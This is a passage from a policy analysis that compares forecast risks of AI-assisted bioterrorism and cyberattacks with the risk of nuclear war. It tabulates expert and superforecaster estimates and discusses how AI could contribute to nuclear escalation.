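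*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models only lone attackers, using historical cases and expert judgement. It assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year. Eleven reviewers produced similar median estimates, with high uncertainty. The Active Site trial found nothing close to a gain of ten percentage points, so the estimate applies to a future in which AI helps novices much more than it did in mid-2025.

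Safeguards could undo most of the increase. Experts in the institute's first study put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. They put it at 0.4% if, in that scenario, governments required frontier models to stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. Those conditions are far from being met, since the best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier and many DNA suppliers still don't have to screen.

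### Putting the estimates on one scale

The table converts the estimates to the same periods. The last column assumes a constant annual chance, which is a poor assumption for AI because the epidemic forecasts were for 2028 alone, and both AI and the defences against it will have changed a lot by the 2040s.

| Source | Event | Minimum deaths | Chance per year | Chance over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
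| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear catastrophe | 10 million | 0.25% | 5% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | 10 million | 0.05% | 1% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war after a crisis like Cuba | None set | 0.02–0.5% | 0.4–10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, baseline | Human-caused epidemic | 100,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI matches top virologists | Human-caused epidemic | 100,000 | 1.5% | 26% |
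| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Human-caused outbreak | 100,000, or $1 trillion of damage | 0.2% | 4% |

The forecast probability of an epidemic is at least as high as that of a nuclear catastrophe, but the two aren't directly comparable because the nuclear forecasts require a hundred times as many deaths. No source converts one threshold into the other, so even a rough comparison has to assume how quickly epidemics become rarer as they get deadlier. If an epidemic a hundred times as deadly is a tenth as likely, which is roughly the pattern in the death tolls of past wars, the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 10 million people would be 0.03% a year at the baseline and 0.15% with the more capable AI. The first is below both nuclear medians, and the second is between them. If an epidemic a hundred times as deadly is only a hundredth as likely, both chances fall well below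 the nuclear figures.

Under the first assumption, the annual risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a million people is about 0.1% at the baseline and 0.5% with the more capable AI. The nuclear medians of 0.05% and 0.25% are only lower bounds at this threshold, because Williams and colleagues didn't ask about wars that kill between one and ten million people. So the 0.5% doesn't show that AI-enabled epidemics are already the larger danger.

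Comparing expected deaths partly avoids the threshold problem. A 0.25% annual chance of at least 10 million deaths comes to at least 25,000 expected deaths a year, and the superforecasters' 0.05% comes to at least 5,000. If the average nuclear catastrophe killed 100 million people, the figures would be 250,000 and 50,000. Dividing the lone-attacker model's extra 12,000 deaths a year by its 0.85-percentage-point rise in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. On these numbers, nuclear war is probably the larger risk today, mostly because it would kill more people if it happened. The gap could close if AI gave novices the kind of help the model assumes, or helped skilled groups make something much worse than influenza.

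In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the same people judged both risks at the same threshold, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Experts gave nuclear weapons a median 8% chance of causing this by 2100, and superforecasters gave 4%. Both groups considered biological risk less likely than nuclear or AI risk to cause a catastrophe, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so the forecasters may not have expected AI to change biology much. Ord, by contrast, gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, over thirty times his figure for nuclear war. He thinks a pathogen designed to kill everyone is more likely to do so than a war whose survivors could rebuild.

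*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger number for AI. Its panel of AI experts estimated a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030, or 12% if governments and companies took practical precautions. These estimates cannot go in the table because "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democracy. NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage without a confirmed death, so ten attacks like it could count as catastrophic. The panel also gave each of the study's 24 AI risks at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe even with precautions, which suggests that many members had in mind harm well short of a million deaths.

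### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Only nine governments can start a nuclear war, and within each only a few people can give the order. An AI-assisted attack could come from anyone with a good enough model, the necessary materials and the will to use them. This difference makes nuclear weapons easier to control. Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that this is the main reason nuclear policy is a poor guide to AI. They point out that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two.

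Klyman and Piliero also argue that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are hard to move across a border unnoticed, whereas nobody can stop an openly released model from spreading. Inspectors can check whether uranium has been enriched to bomb grade, but no similar threshold separates a peaceful AI model from a dangerous one, since a model that helps design a drug may also help design a poison. They exaggerate the contrast slightly by saying that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, since France has done it for decades to make reactor fuel. The closest AI equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chips needed for training. Governments can track these chips to some extent, but that does little to control a model that is already public.

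Deterrence is the largest difference. The threat of retaliation may have prevented nuclear war for eight decades, because a government that fires a missile reveals where it came from and can expect missiles in return. That threat offers much less protection against the person Bostrom worries about, who doesn't mind dying and might never be identified. A pathogen has no launch site to trace, and an engineered outbreak could look natural at first. Years after COVID-19 appeared, governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory. Hackers can route an attack through other countries' computers to implicate someone else.

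Deterrence is meant to prevent nuclear war, but it also creates a risk of one. To make retaliation believable, states keep weapons ready to launch, and an American president can order their use without anyone else's consent. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and no one can call it back. One mistaken decision could therefore kill tens of millions of people within hours. A terrorist could also make one irreversible decision by releasing a contagious pathogen, but the deaths would come over months, giving governments some time to respond. Killing as many people with drones or most kinds of cyberattack would take a long series of successful attacks.

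These differences affect what governments can usefully copy from nuclear policy. Klyman and Piliero recommend agreements on behaviour over attempts to restrict access to the technology. Their models include the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other, and the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. American officials later accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge. Such agreements could help with states, but not with terrorists, who won't sign them. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) accepts more of the analogy because both technologies can cause irreversible harm, but adds that AI spreads so much faster that treaties may come too late.

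The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects to comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, warning that this encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. It suggests nuclear winter as a better comparison, because AI disrupts connected systems in ways that are uncertain and build on one another. Its examples are disinformation, polarisation and fake media.

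That fairly describes many of AI's effects, but it doesn't fit the weapons equally well. The release of a contagious pathogen is a distinct event, even if the deaths take months. The description fits a long blackout better, because one failure would lead to another. Nuclear war may also work this way, if the famine estimates are right.

### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war. Treating AI and nuclear weapons as competing concerns overlooks this connection.

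AI could lead to nuclear war most directly if it were allowed to authorise a launch or choose the targets. The Soviet Union built something close to this in the 1980s, called Perimeter. Once leaders switched it on in a crisis, it could set off a launch if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, although a few human operators remained involved. Few governments seem interested in going further. There are also few images of real nuclear targets, such as mobile missile launchers, for training AI models to recognise them.

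In November 2024, President Biden of the United States and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is easy to make but hard to verify, because neither country will let the other inspect the software in its command systems. It also doesn't address the other five routes.

AI could make a bad decision about nuclear weapons more likely even if a person has the final say. It could speed up a conflict, leaving leaders less time to check a warning, and they might act early merely because they believe an enemy's AI is faster. Fake images or messages could mislead them about what the enemy is doing. Errors could also enter through systems that support nuclear forces without controlling them, such as power grids and intelligence databases. Maas and colleagues call it inadvertent escalation when leaders act on false information, and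 accidental escalation when people and machines fail together and no one makes a properly informed decision to launch.

Hacking is the route most closely connected to wider access. An intruder could disrupt the computers that carry warnings and orders, or break into a conventional military network that also serves nuclear forces. The victim might mistake either for the start of a nuclear attack. The intruder could be a third party trying to start a war between two others, which Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation. A group that could never build a nuclear weapon might in this way cause a state to use one. It would have to get into some of the world's best-protected networks, or at least convince their owners that a rival state had done so. This is less far-fetched than it was in 2023 because AI models can now take over a hardened test network, though such tests are weak evidence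 of how an actual nuclear command system would respond.

The last route is through a threat to nuclear-armed submarines, which deter attack because enemies can't find them all. If AI and underwater drones made them easier to track, a government might fear losing its ability to retaliate and decide to fire first in a crisis. In the expert survey by Williams and colleagues, however, easier detection of submarines did not change the median participant's forecast of nuclear catastrophe. Participants may have thought that navies would adapt, or that a state with hundreds of other warheads could still retaliate.

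### From a small war to a nuclear one

Kempkey and colleagues look at an earlier stage, the smaller wars that might draw in the great powers. They break the danger down into four factors:

Chance of a great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposing sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders defuse)

AI could affect each of the last three. Cheap, deniable AI weapons make it easier for a great power to help one side in someone else's war. An autonomous weapon might attack a great power's ship or advisers by mistake, and false information could then make it harder for governments to de-escalate. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because an incident between Chinese and Philippine vessels could trigger America's defense treaty with the Philippines. They also point to India and Pakistan, where great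 powers now back opposite sides, and to Sudan, where at least six outside states support the combatants.

The main objection is that dozens of proxy wars took place during the Cold War and none led to a direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues reply that the risk was high and leaders managed it well, though sometimes only barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from 1977 to 1984, nearly three a week. During the Cuban missile crisis, a rushed alert at Malmstrom Air Force Base left a single crew physically able to launch nuclear missiles without authorization.

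The false alarms support both sides of this argument, since they show how often things went wrong and how reliably people caught the mistakes. The record of the proxy wars is only partly reassuring. If there were 50 of them and each had a 6% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance that none of them did. A much lower risk per war fits the record better, but the record cannot show that the risk was negligible.

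The last factor in the formula deserves the most attention because small changes in it have large effects. If leaders normally defuse 99% of dangerous confrontations, and AI-generated confusion lowers that to 98%, the share that lead to war doubles from 1% to 2%. AI could also reduce this share by recognising false alarms or helping governments communicate. Kempkey and colleagues think the overall risk is somewhat more likely than not to increase, but the increase may be small, and they give no number.

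Even a small increase in the risk of nuclear war could matter more than AI-assisted terrorism. Suppose AI raised the annual chance of nuclear catastrophe by a fifth, from the experts' estimate of 0.25% to 0.3%. If such a catastrophe killed 100 million people on average, that would add 50,000 expected deaths a year, about four times the increase in the lone-attacker model. The one-fifth increase is hypothetical, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure. But existing arsenals are so large that AI could make a catastrophe substantially more likely without giving anyone a new weapon.
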